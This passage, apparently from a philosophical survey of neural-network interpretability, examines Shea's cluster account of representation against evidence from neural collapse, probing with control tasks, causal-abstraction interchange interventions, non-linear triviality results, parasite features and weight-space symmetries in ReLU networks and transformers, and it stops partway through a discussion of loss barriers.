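They conclude that neural collapse is mainly a result of how training works and reveals little about how well a network does on new inputs. Someone could build a network that collapses its training images perfectly but answers at random on everything else. A network that sees each training example at most once will not collapse on those examples, yet it can do just as well on new ones. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, also found that collapse in training does not guarantee that a network will do well on test data.

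By contrast, *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves theorems linking a smaller spread over all possible samples to better test accuracy. It also proves that the gap between this spread and the spread on the training set is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples in a class. This bound is consistent with the finding that test images spread less as the training set grows, but it still allows a large gap in any particular network.

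Shea's conditions require a new sample to fall in the right cluster, but not to collapse to its centre. It is hard, however, to say where a cluster ends. If its boundary fits tightly around the collapsed training points, many test images will fall outside every cluster, including some that the network classifies correctly. If each cluster includes every point nearer to its centre than to any other centre, every new image will automatically fall in some cluster. In a network that chooses the nearest class average, falling in the right cluster would then be the same thing as getting the right answer, so it could not explain why the network got the answer right. Clusters can explain something only if their boundaries lie between these extremes, and the procedure does not specify where to draw them.

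Recent work shows that full collapse is far from universal, even on training data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original 2020 experiments, the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for ImageNet, the hardest set of images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a normal length of training on two image datasets and two text datasets. Networks can also classify well without tight clusters. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compared a normal CIFAR-10 network with one trained under a penalty against collapse, and found that the paper's geometric measure of generalisation worked for both.

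These studies mostly concern the last hidden layer, where clusters tend to match the output classes. Intermediate categories, such as vowels in NETtalk, are more likely to appear in earlier layers or earlier in training. In a preliminary experiment by Hui and colleagues, the last of three hidden layers collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small language models to label combinations of two colours and four shapes. Each of the eight combinations had its own label, and nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle and a red square had anything in common. The last layer still grouped inputs by colour and shape at first. With enough training, especially in the larger models, these groups faded and the points collapsed by label.

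The early groups are the kind of cluster that Shea's account requires, since they correspond to properties that the outputs do not name. But they cannot explain how a model still gives the right labels after they disappear, unless they persist in other layers. Zhao and colleagues found that they sometimes do, in the earlier and middle layers.

Full-sized language models do not collapse in this way. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) sorted the activity in a late layer of 14 such models by which token came next, then grouped the tokens into ten broad categories. In all but one atypical model, differences between the categories accounted for only 4 to 12% of the variation in activity, while 79 to 91% was variation among cases where the same token came next in different contexts. Abrahao argues that this spread is stored information about the context rather than a sign that training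 stopped too early. A proof for the simplest case shows that some spread is unavoidable if the right choice within a category depends on context. A version of the cluster proposal that used only these broad categories would therefore discard most of the variation in the layer's activity.

Abrahao also tested how strong the evidence for clusters was. *K-means*, a common grouping method, divides points into as many groups as the researcher chooses, whether or not there are gaps between them. Abrahao applied it to random clouds of points with the same overall shape as the models' activity but no linguistic structure. The groups in the real activity were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as those in the random clouds. This comparison was deliberately strict and may understate how much structure the models had learned, because the categories help give the activity its overall shape. Still,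 groups found in a hidden layer are weak evidence for clusters unless they are more distinct than the groups the same method finds in random points.

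## Picking out a property of the mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds that a network's hidden activity forms separate clusters for vowels and consonants. This difference meets the mechanism criterion only if it helps the network produce its output. Clustering does not show whether it does, because it only records where the activity falls. Researchers have developed tests that provide better evidence, but they have found that these tests can also easily mislead.

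### Reading information out of a layer

Researchers usually look for information in a layer by training a *probe*, a classifier that takes in the layer's activity and predicts some property of the input. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines the language model BERT classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. A probe for parts of speech could show whether BERT's activity at that word looks like its activity for verbs. But the researcher's explanation also requires the rest of the model to use this information when it classifies the sentence, and a successful probe is no evidence of that. Harding therefore treats carrying information and using it as separate conditions on representation.

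In the hidden layer of the XOR network B, $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $x_1 - x_2$, so a probe that subtracts one activation from the other can distinguish the input (1, 0) from (0, 1) without error. But the output unit adds the two activations, so the network does not use this information.

Another worry is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and trains the same kind of probe on text relabelled this way. The new labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They found that simple linear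 probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, with similar accuracy on the real labels.

Other researchers disputed the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are unnaturally easy to memorise because they give each word only one label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored about 94% on the real labels and 74% on the random ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, compares each of its 50 main probes with control probes.

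Control tasks help to separate what the probe has learned from what the layer contains, but they can't show that the network uses that information. The probe on network B is a single subtraction with nothing to memorise, and it still reads out a distinction that the network doesn't use.

To find out what a network uses, researchers turned to *interventions*, setting an internal state from outside and observing what changes downstream. Replacing B's hidden activity (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves the answer the same, but replacing it with (0, 0) changes the answer from 1 to 0. These two interventions are enough to reject the idea that B depends on which input is on. Williams and colleagues count this link with intervention among the main virtues of mechanistic explanation, because if we know which parts produce a behaviour, we also know how to change it.

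### Matching interventions on a network and an algorithm

To show that a network works the way a description says, we must show that a range of interventions have the effects the description predicts, because a single intervention can show only that a state has some effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) states this requirement using the theory of *causal abstraction*.

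In this theory, a *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from those of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the activations of its units. A simple algorithm is also a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result. The most basic intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, which holds the variable at a chosen value regardless of the other variables' values.

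Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed, low-level model (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler, high-level one (the algorithm). The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in the domain of $\omega$. The symbols mean the following:

- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after that intervention.
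- $\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the full list of values that the network's variables take when it runs.
- $\tau$ translates this list into values for the algorithm's variables.
- $\omega(i)$ is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after it.
- $\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$ is the list of values the algorithm's variables then take.

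We get the same result whether we run the network with an intervention and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive abstraction* does so by assigning each high-level variable its own group of units, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for computing the variable's value from that group's activations. Some units may belong to no group.

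### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task psychologists use to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the objects coded as four binary inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, a simple circuit does this in two steps. It first sets $B_1$ to 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and to 0 otherwise, and sets $B_2$ the same way from $x_3$ and $x_4$. It then sets the answer $C$ to 1 if $B_1 = B_2$ and to 0 otherwise. Each comparison is an XNOR, the opposite of XOR.

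The network, which simplifies one in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), has two hidden layers of four units. The first layer computes

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad a_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad a_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

which amounts to two copies of network B's hidden layer side by side. Write $p$ for $a_1 + a_2$ and $q$ for $a_3 + a_4$. With binary inputs, $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\text{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit gives these four activations the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so that

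$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big).$$

The proposed mapping assigns $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $B_1$, which counts as 1 when they are equal. It assigns $a_3$ and $a_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way, and $C$ counts as 1 when $y \le 0$. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

The last two weights must be negative, so a printed version without the minus signs is wrong. With +0.99, an input such as (1, 0, 1, 0), where neither pair matches, would give $y = 1.98$ and $C = 0$, but the right answer is 1. With −0.99, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so $C$ is correctly 1.

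We can now test the mapping with an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on a base input but sets some of its units to the values they had on a source input. Below, the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the source input, which supplies the values of $a_3$ and $a_4$, is (1, 0, 1, 1).

| Run | $(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$ | $p, q$ | $y$ | $C$ according to the network | $C$ according to the circuit |
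|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | $B_1 = 1, B_2 = 0$, so 0 |
| Source input | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | $B_1 = 0, B_2 = 1$, so 0 |
| Base input with the source's $a_3, a_4$ | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | $B_1 = 1, B_2 = 1$, so 1 |

The network normally gives the answer 0 for both inputs, but it gives 1 for the combination, as the circuit predicts. This is strong evidence that $a_3$ and $a_4$ carry information to the rest of the network about whether the second pair matches. We can also check every case at once, because with binary inputs $y$ is 0 when $p = q$ and 0.01 when they differ. Any exchange of $B_1$'s or $B_2$'s units between any two of the sixteen inputs will therefore agree with the circuit.

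The agreement depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), neither pair matches and the circuit outputs 1, but $y$ is about 0.008, which counts as 0. An algorithm can therefore correctly describe a network for one range of inputs but not for a wider one.

### Trained networks need a change of coordinates

Each variable in this network has its own units by design. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers looked for the same two-step circuit in a network trained on the task by backpropagation and found no groups of units corresponding to $B_1$ and $B_2$. The researchers found the circuit only after they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer. A rotation describes the same activity in new coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of the original activations.

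A *translation* is any change of a system's variables that can be reversed without losing information. Geiger and colleagues argue that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, provided the translation comes from a suitable class. Their account leaves open which classes are suitable, and the most serious objection to the method concerns this question.

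Researchers usually find the translation by training. In *distributed alignment search*, they choose an algorithm, decide how many coordinates each of its variables should have, and adjust the translation by gradient descent until interchange interventions on the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They then measure the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of new interchanges for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. As with probes, the worry is that a powerful translation, because it is trained, might itself supply the algorithm it was supposed to find in the network.

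### Finding an algorithm that is not there

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivial to say that a physical system implements a computation. Requiring the mapping to hold under interventions looked like a good defence, because an arbitrary mapping should fail as soon as someone changes the system.

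Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this defence fails if translations can be as complicated as we like. Their theorem covers interchange interventions and rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. Every possible output can be produced from some state of each layer.
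4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The second and third assumptions help explain why. If each hidden state belongs to only one input, a complicated enough translation can identify the input and compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. If every output is reachable from the layer, the translation can also map the result of any interchange to a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. This procedure does not depend on how the network itself gets from input to output.

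Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that translations of this kind can be learned. They trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs, this time with each object coded as four numbers. With linear translations, accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might reasonably have concluded that the algorithm's variables were in the earlier layers. But accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when the translation was non-linear and was itself a neural network. Accuracy with a non-linear translation also exceeded 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

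They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a non-linear translation achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size.

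These results show that a perfect match is not enough to meet the mechanism criterion. To meet it, a property must be one the network uses to perform its task, and an untrained model that cannot do the task has no such property.

### Many explanations of one small network

The difficulty also arises without the elaborate translations used in those experiments. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the usual tests would select a single explanation, so they trained a small network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to check all of its parts.

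They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under every interchange. This search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

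Two algorithms for XOR can be quite different. One might check that at least one input is on but not both, which is close to what network A does. Another might check for the first input without the second, and for the second without the first, as network B does. A and B are separate networks, so describing them differently creates no conflict. But Méloux and colleagues found more than one perfectly matching algorithm in the same network.

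Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

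Some of these disagreements are minor, because two explanations may describe the same steps and differ only over which units carry them out. The mechanism criterion also requires "some underlying property", so a network can have several. Williams and colleagues defend this kind of pluralism. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without choosing one true description, and researchers can divide up a network in different ways for different purposes. This is a good answer when the explanations are at different levels of detail. It is less convincing when explanations at the same level attribute different intermediate steps to one network, as many of those found by Méloux and colleagues do.

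A more pragmatic answer is to accept an explanation if it lets us predict and control the network, even if rival explanations exist. Those who want more can demand that an explanation account for all of the network's states, or that the parts it leaves out be shown to have no effect. Méloux and colleagues consider both options. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

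### Restricting the translations

The most popular response to the triviality result is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This is reasonable because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives, so the next layer could easily use a variable that a weighted sum can recover. Some of the evidence is also encouraging. In the experiment with names, the largest Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear translation was almost perfectly accurate from the start, whereas the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference for linear translations.

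A search limited to linear translations could miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by storing them in a plainly non-linear way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the restriction also fails to rule out some false variables.

The argument starts with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. An extra neuron in this model has activation $g$, which is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. Let $n$ be the activity that controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". Suppose that $n = -0.5$ for singular subjects. We can also describe $g$ and $n$ with the coordinates $u = g + n$ and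 $v = n - g$, which are a rotation by 45 degrees, apart from scale.

| Sentence begins | $g$ | $n$ | $u$ | $v$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The man's sentence with the woman's $u$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The interchange changes the verb even though the model does not choose between "is" and "are" according to the subject's gender. The new coordinate $u$ combines a neuron that registers gender but does not affect the output with a direction that affects the output but does not register gender. The paper calls the result a *parasite feature* and reports one for gender and verb number in a real model, Pythia-1b, found using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It also proves that an invertible linear translation can create such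 features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output.

A second example is more troubling because it tests a plausible hypothesis, unlike the idea that English verbs agree with gender. The model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural guess is that it has an internal variable for carrying the one, as when 27 + 64 gives 11 in the units column. Using the same kind of translation, Sutter and colleagues found two coordinates that seemed to contain this variable. Replacing "carry" with "no carry" there should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such interventions worked well. Yet when they removed both coordinates from the model's activity, it still got 98.8% of sums right. Removing random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The model evidently hardly needed these coordinates to add, although the researchers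 acknowledge that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what is removed.

A successful interchange shows that a researcher can control the output through a certain state, but not that the network normally uses that state to produce the output. Removing the state is a useful further check, as is comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. These two directions were at right angles for the carry variable, but could be aligned for ordinary subject-verb agreement in number.

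### Asking for predictions

The other main response is to require an algorithm found in this way to predict what the network does in new cases. There is some evidence that this helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear translations on sentences with names absent from the translations' training data, accuracy was low. The translations had apparently learned facts about particular names, not a general variable for the order of names. But the new cases must differ enough from the training data. The same translations did well on new sentences with familiar names, and the parasite features also passed tests on sentences held back from training.

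Geiger and colleagues favour a response of this kind, but they don't think the triviality theorem refutes their account of implementation. If a network performs a task, the theorem guarantees that, for any suitable algorithm, some set of interventions would let us control the network in terms of that algorithm. They suggest this could be good news, since being able to control a system is a mark of a good causal explanation. They concede that the interventions may be far too complicated for anyone to find or carry out.

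They also describe a circuit that most people would hesitate to say implements the two-step algorithm. It computes the final answer to the two-pair task from all four inputs in a single step. It separately computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. A translation turns this circuit into the two-step one, with $B_1$ in the idle variable that holds the unused result. But to set $B_1$ to 0, we have to both change the idle variable and replace the function that computes the answer. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the one-step circuit implements the two-step algorithm. But they agree that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of what the system would do with unfamiliar inputs, and that the variables used to explain this should be native to the way the system works.

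That second judgement is the one that matters for the mechanism criterion. Shea requires a property that inputs cause and that in turn causes outputs. The idle variable and the neuron for gender each meet only half of this requirement. The mechanism criterion therefore excludes them, though a theory of implementation could perhaps include them.

### Whether networks process regions

Townsend credits the philosopher Jon Opie with an objection to Shea's clusters. Each input produces one pattern of activity, which the next layer transforms, so the network never processes a cluster. If contents are supposed to help cause the network's behaviour, and not merely help us explain it, then a cluster, which is a region of activation space, seems like the wrong kind of thing to carry them.

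Townsend replies that we can take a claim about a region as a claim about all the points in it, where each point is a vehicle and they all have the same content. The network is sensitive to the region in the sense that it transforms all these points in ways that lead to the same classification. This differs slightly from Shea's view, which assigns the content to the cluster itself.

The two-pair network supports the reply. When the first pair does not match, its first two hidden units can be at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and $B_1$ counts as 0 in both cases. No unit receives the set of these two points as input, but exchanging one point for the other never changes the answer, and exchanging either for (0, 0) always does. The answer therefore depends on which set the pattern belongs to, and a causal claim about the set requires only that.

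Grouping patterns by distance would separate (1, 0) from (0, 1) here, as it did in network B, but interventions can correct the grouping. To test a proposed cluster, a researcher can swap patterns within it for one another, then swap them for patterns outside it. In a classifier with one answer per cluster, only the second kind of swap should change the answer.

NETtalk would need a more careful version of the test. Replacing one vowel's hidden activity with another's should change the sound, so the points in the vowel group do not all lead to the same output. If the group as a whole plays a part in the mechanism, the replacement should preserve whatever vowels have in common at the output, such as having some value for vowel height. Replacing a vowel's activity with a consonant's should remove that shared property.

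## Abstracting from particular weights and activations

Swapping one vowel's activity for another's in NETtalk treats some differences between patterns as unimportant. The abstraction criterion requires an account to ignore some of a network's details, but it does not specify which ones. The easiest details to ignore are those that don't affect any output. A *symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input, much as switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not the temperature. An account of how a network works should therefore give the same result before and after a symmetry is applied.

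### Three harmless changes

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries, three of which matter most for ordinary hidden layers.

- **Swapping units.** If two hidden units exchange all their incoming and outgoing connections, the next layer receives the same sums as before. NETtalk's 80 hidden units can be put in about $7 \times 10^{118}$ different orders, all with the same output.
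- **Flipping signs.** Some networks use the activation function tanh, which resembles the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of a unit's bias and incoming weights reverses its activation. Reversing its outgoing weights as well cancels the effect.
- **Rescaling.** For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the effect.

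In activation space, a swap exchanges two axes and a sign flip reflects the space. Neither changes the distance between any two points, so neither can change a grouping based on distance. Rescaling stretches only one axis, which does change distances.

Suppose three inputs produce the activation vectors P, Q and R in a layer of two ReLU units. We multiply unit 1's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

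| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| R | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Distance from P to Q | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from P to R | 2 | 2 |

The network's output is the same for every input, but P's nearest neighbour is now R instead of Q. A method that sorts the points into two groups would put P with Q before the change and with R after it. If P and Q came from red cards and R from a blue one, someone applying Shea's rule for assigning contents could find a cluster for red in the first network, but in the second would have to look for something that a red card and a blue card have in common.

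Shea requires only relative distances within a layer, which stay the same if every unit is rescaled by the same factor but can change if the factors differ. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation across the samples would cancel any rescaling. In this example, P would then be equally far from Q and R. But this correction would also give every unit the same spread, including any that have almost no effect on the next layer.

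### Why sigmoid networks escape

NETtalk and many of the other networks that Shea discussed had sigmoid units, which cannot be rescaled in this way. A sigmoid unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1. Larger incoming weights make its curve steeper but don't raise this upper limit, so no choice of weights could move Q to (10, 0).

The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights apart from swaps and sign flips. Mathematicians have proved similar results for other activation functions that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. The sigmoid's version of a sign flip replaces an activation $a$ with $1 - a$, which also preserves distances. The exact symmetries of these networks therefore don't change raw distances.

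It is less safe under changes that barely affect what the network computes. Tanh is nearly a straight line near 0. Suppose a tanh unit's incoming sum always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If we halve its incoming weights and double its outgoing ones, its largest contribution to the next layer changes only from about 0.0997 to 0.0999 times the original outgoing weight, but distances along that unit's axis shrink by about half.

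ReLU networks have further symmetries that nobody has fully catalogued. For instance, the incoming weights of a unit that is never active can take many different values without changing the network's output.

### Measuring distance by its effects

Shea saw that the same distance may matter more in one part of activation space than in another, depending on the outgoing weights and the next layer's activation function. The thesis suggests a refinement called *processing topography analysis*, which maps a hidden layer by the differences it makes to the next layer. One version goes as follows:

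1. At each point in the hidden layer's activation space, including points that no sample produces, find out how much a small change in activity alters the next layer's response.
2. Choose a threshold for what counts as a large effect, and use it to mark boundaries. Adjust it until there are roughly as many regions as there were clusters.
3. Consider merging clusters that fall in the same region and splitting those that cross a boundary, and check that the resulting groups can have fairly simple contents.

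The basic idea handles P, Q and R by measuring the size of the difference between the effects of two patterns $h$ and $h'$ on the sums in the next layer, $\lVert W(h - h') \rVert$, instead of the distance between the patterns. Suppose the next layer has one unit, with a weight of 1 from each hidden unit. P and Q then differ by 1 in their effects, and P and R by 2. After the rescaling, the weights are 0.1 and 1, but P and Q still differ by $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and P and R by 2.

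This works in general. If a matrix $D$ rescales the hidden units, the outgoing weights become $WD^{-1}$, and

$$WD^{-1}(Dh - Dh') = W(h - h').$$

The original layout of the three points isn't privileged either. If the original weights had been 4 and 1, P and Q would have differed by 4 and P and R by only 2, both before and after the rescaling, so P would have been closer to R than to Q by this measure.

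Shea's more detailed procedure does not fully share this advantage, because it starts from "small" changes in activity, and what counts as small depends on the scale. With original weights of 1, moving 0.1 along unit 1's axis changes the next unit's sum by 0.1 before the rescaling but only 0.01 after it. A fixed threshold could therefore draw different boundaries in two networks that compute the same function. Comparing the effects of the points themselves avoids this problem, because rescaling moves the points too.

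If a deeper network's next layer is also a hidden layer of ReLU units, its units can be rescaled as well. Suppose one of them receives only $h_1$ and another only $h_2$, both with a weight of 1. Multiplying the activation of the first by 10 makes P and Q differ by 10 in their effects, while P and R still differ by 2, so the order is reversed again. Measuring effects at the output layer would avoid this problem, because the task fixes what the outputs should be, but two hidden patterns that lead to the same output would then be at zero distance, and the groups would largely repeat the output classes.

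NETtalk has only one hidden layer, so the next layer is the output layer. By this measure, its vowels would be close together because their output codes are similar.

Shea offers processing topography analysis as an optional refinement of the cluster proposal. Treating it as optional is reasonable for sigmoid networks, but in a ReLU network raw distance depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, so the proposal needs some kind of correction.

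### How much an account may leave out

An account should at least ignore differences that come only from symmetries. It is harder to determine how much more it should ignore. In Shea's nested clusters, for example, one cluster might represent dogs and another cats, while a larger cluster containing both represents mammals, so several levels of description are available.

We can say exactly when a level is detailed enough for a given purpose. Let $T$ be the transformation from the hidden layer to the next, $g$ a way of sorting hidden patterns into groups, and $k$ a way of sorting the next layer's patterns. The hidden groups are detailed enough if

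$$g(h) = g(h') \quad \text{implies} \quad k(T(h)) = k(T(h')).$$

Knowing the hidden group is enough to know the next group. In NETtalk, a single group for vowels can explain why a vowel letter gets a vowel sound, but explaining why it gets the correct vowel sound requires smaller groups.

The condition rules out descriptions that omit too much for the purpose at hand, but it allows trivial ones. The network that sorted coloured cards had hidden clusters for red, orange and blue, which are detailed enough to determine whether the answer is "warm" or "cool". If we merge red and orange, the two remaining groups still determine the answer, but they are just the two answers under other names. The description then omits that the network reaches "warm" through two separate clusters.

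A grouping is too coarse if someone could work it out from the network's outputs alone. It then adds nothing to an input-output description, and the mechanism criterion excludes such descriptions.

Several levels may lie between these limits. The abstraction criterion does not determine which one to use, so the choice has to rest partly on content, as Shea proposes.

### What is arbitrary in a transformer

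Most current language models are *transformers*, which have more symmetries than the networks discussed so far. Their distinctive component is the *attention head*, which moves information between positions in a text. The head computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current position and another called a *key* for each position it can draw on. To score each of those positions, it multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in the key and adds up the products. The higher a position's score, the more information the head moves from it.

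Only the score affects the rest of the network. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the score is $3 + 2 = 5$. If we multiply the first number in every query by 10 and divide the first number in every key by 10, they become (10, 2) and (0.3, 1), and the score is still 5. More generally, we can apply any invertible matrix $G$ to the queries if we make the opposite change to the keys:

$$(Gq)^\top (G^{-\top}k) = q^\top k.$$

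Such a matrix can shear and stretch the space of queries in any direction, so distances and angles between queries are largely arbitrary. Clusters of queries based on raw distance would be even less trustworthy than clusters in a ReLU layer. Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. $G$ then has to be compatible with these rotations, which leaves fewer harmless changes. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete account of the symmetries of standard transformers, including transformers with rotary position encoding.

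*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that, within a single attention head, differences that are real at one stage can disappear at a later one. The scores do not depend on which coordinates the queries and keys use. Softmax then turns the scores into proportions, which stay the same if we add the same number to every score. Finally, the head adds up the information from different positions, and different contributions can have the same total. This bases levels of description on the network's operations, so we do not need to choose how finely to divide a cloud of points.

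The symmetries are also relevant to whether single units can be vehicles. Swaps and rescalings in a ReLU layer never mix units, so each unit remains active for the same inputs. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues report an argument that this supports interpreting such networks unit by unit instead of through arbitrary combinations of units. This is awkward for Shea, because single units pass a test that raw clusters fail. But it shows only that a description of units still holds after harmless changes to one network. A separately trained network may have no matching units, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg found with NETtalk. In an attention head, the individual numbers in a query fail even this test, because $G$ can mix them.

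Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, list symmetries for a complete language model, from the numbers that encode each input token to the output predictions. Besides the changes to queries and keys, one can make similar changes to the matrices that carry information out of a head, reorder the heads in a layer, and reorder the hidden units between attention layers. One can also reorder the coordinates of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, if every layer uses the new order. They note that their list omits some rescalings and sign flips.

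They then built networks that take another model's weights as input and ignore these arbitrary differences. Compared with earlier networks of the same general kind, theirs had 25% less error in predicting the mixture of texts a model had been trained on, and half the error in identifying which weights further training had altered. A network can evidently ignore the symmetries and still detect what training has put into a model. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) goes further and proposes rewriting a transformer's computations in terms of relations that do not depend on the choice of internal coordinates.

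### Whether trained networks are rearranged copies

If two trained networks differed only by symmetries, an account that ignored only those symmetries would hold for both. Researchers test whether two networks differ only in this way by trying to *align* them, which means rearranging one until its weights match the other's as closely as possible. They then mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and see how well the resulting networks perform.

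The XOR network B shows why alignment is necessary. Its first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and its second has (−1, 1). If we swap the units, we get a copy that computes the same function. But averaging the weights of B and its copy gives both hidden units incoming weights of (0, 0). The averaged network outputs 0 for every input, which is wrong for two of the four. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get B back.

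Researchers measure the damage with the *loss barrier*. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss, or error, of a network with weights $\theta$. For two networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the barrier is the largest value of

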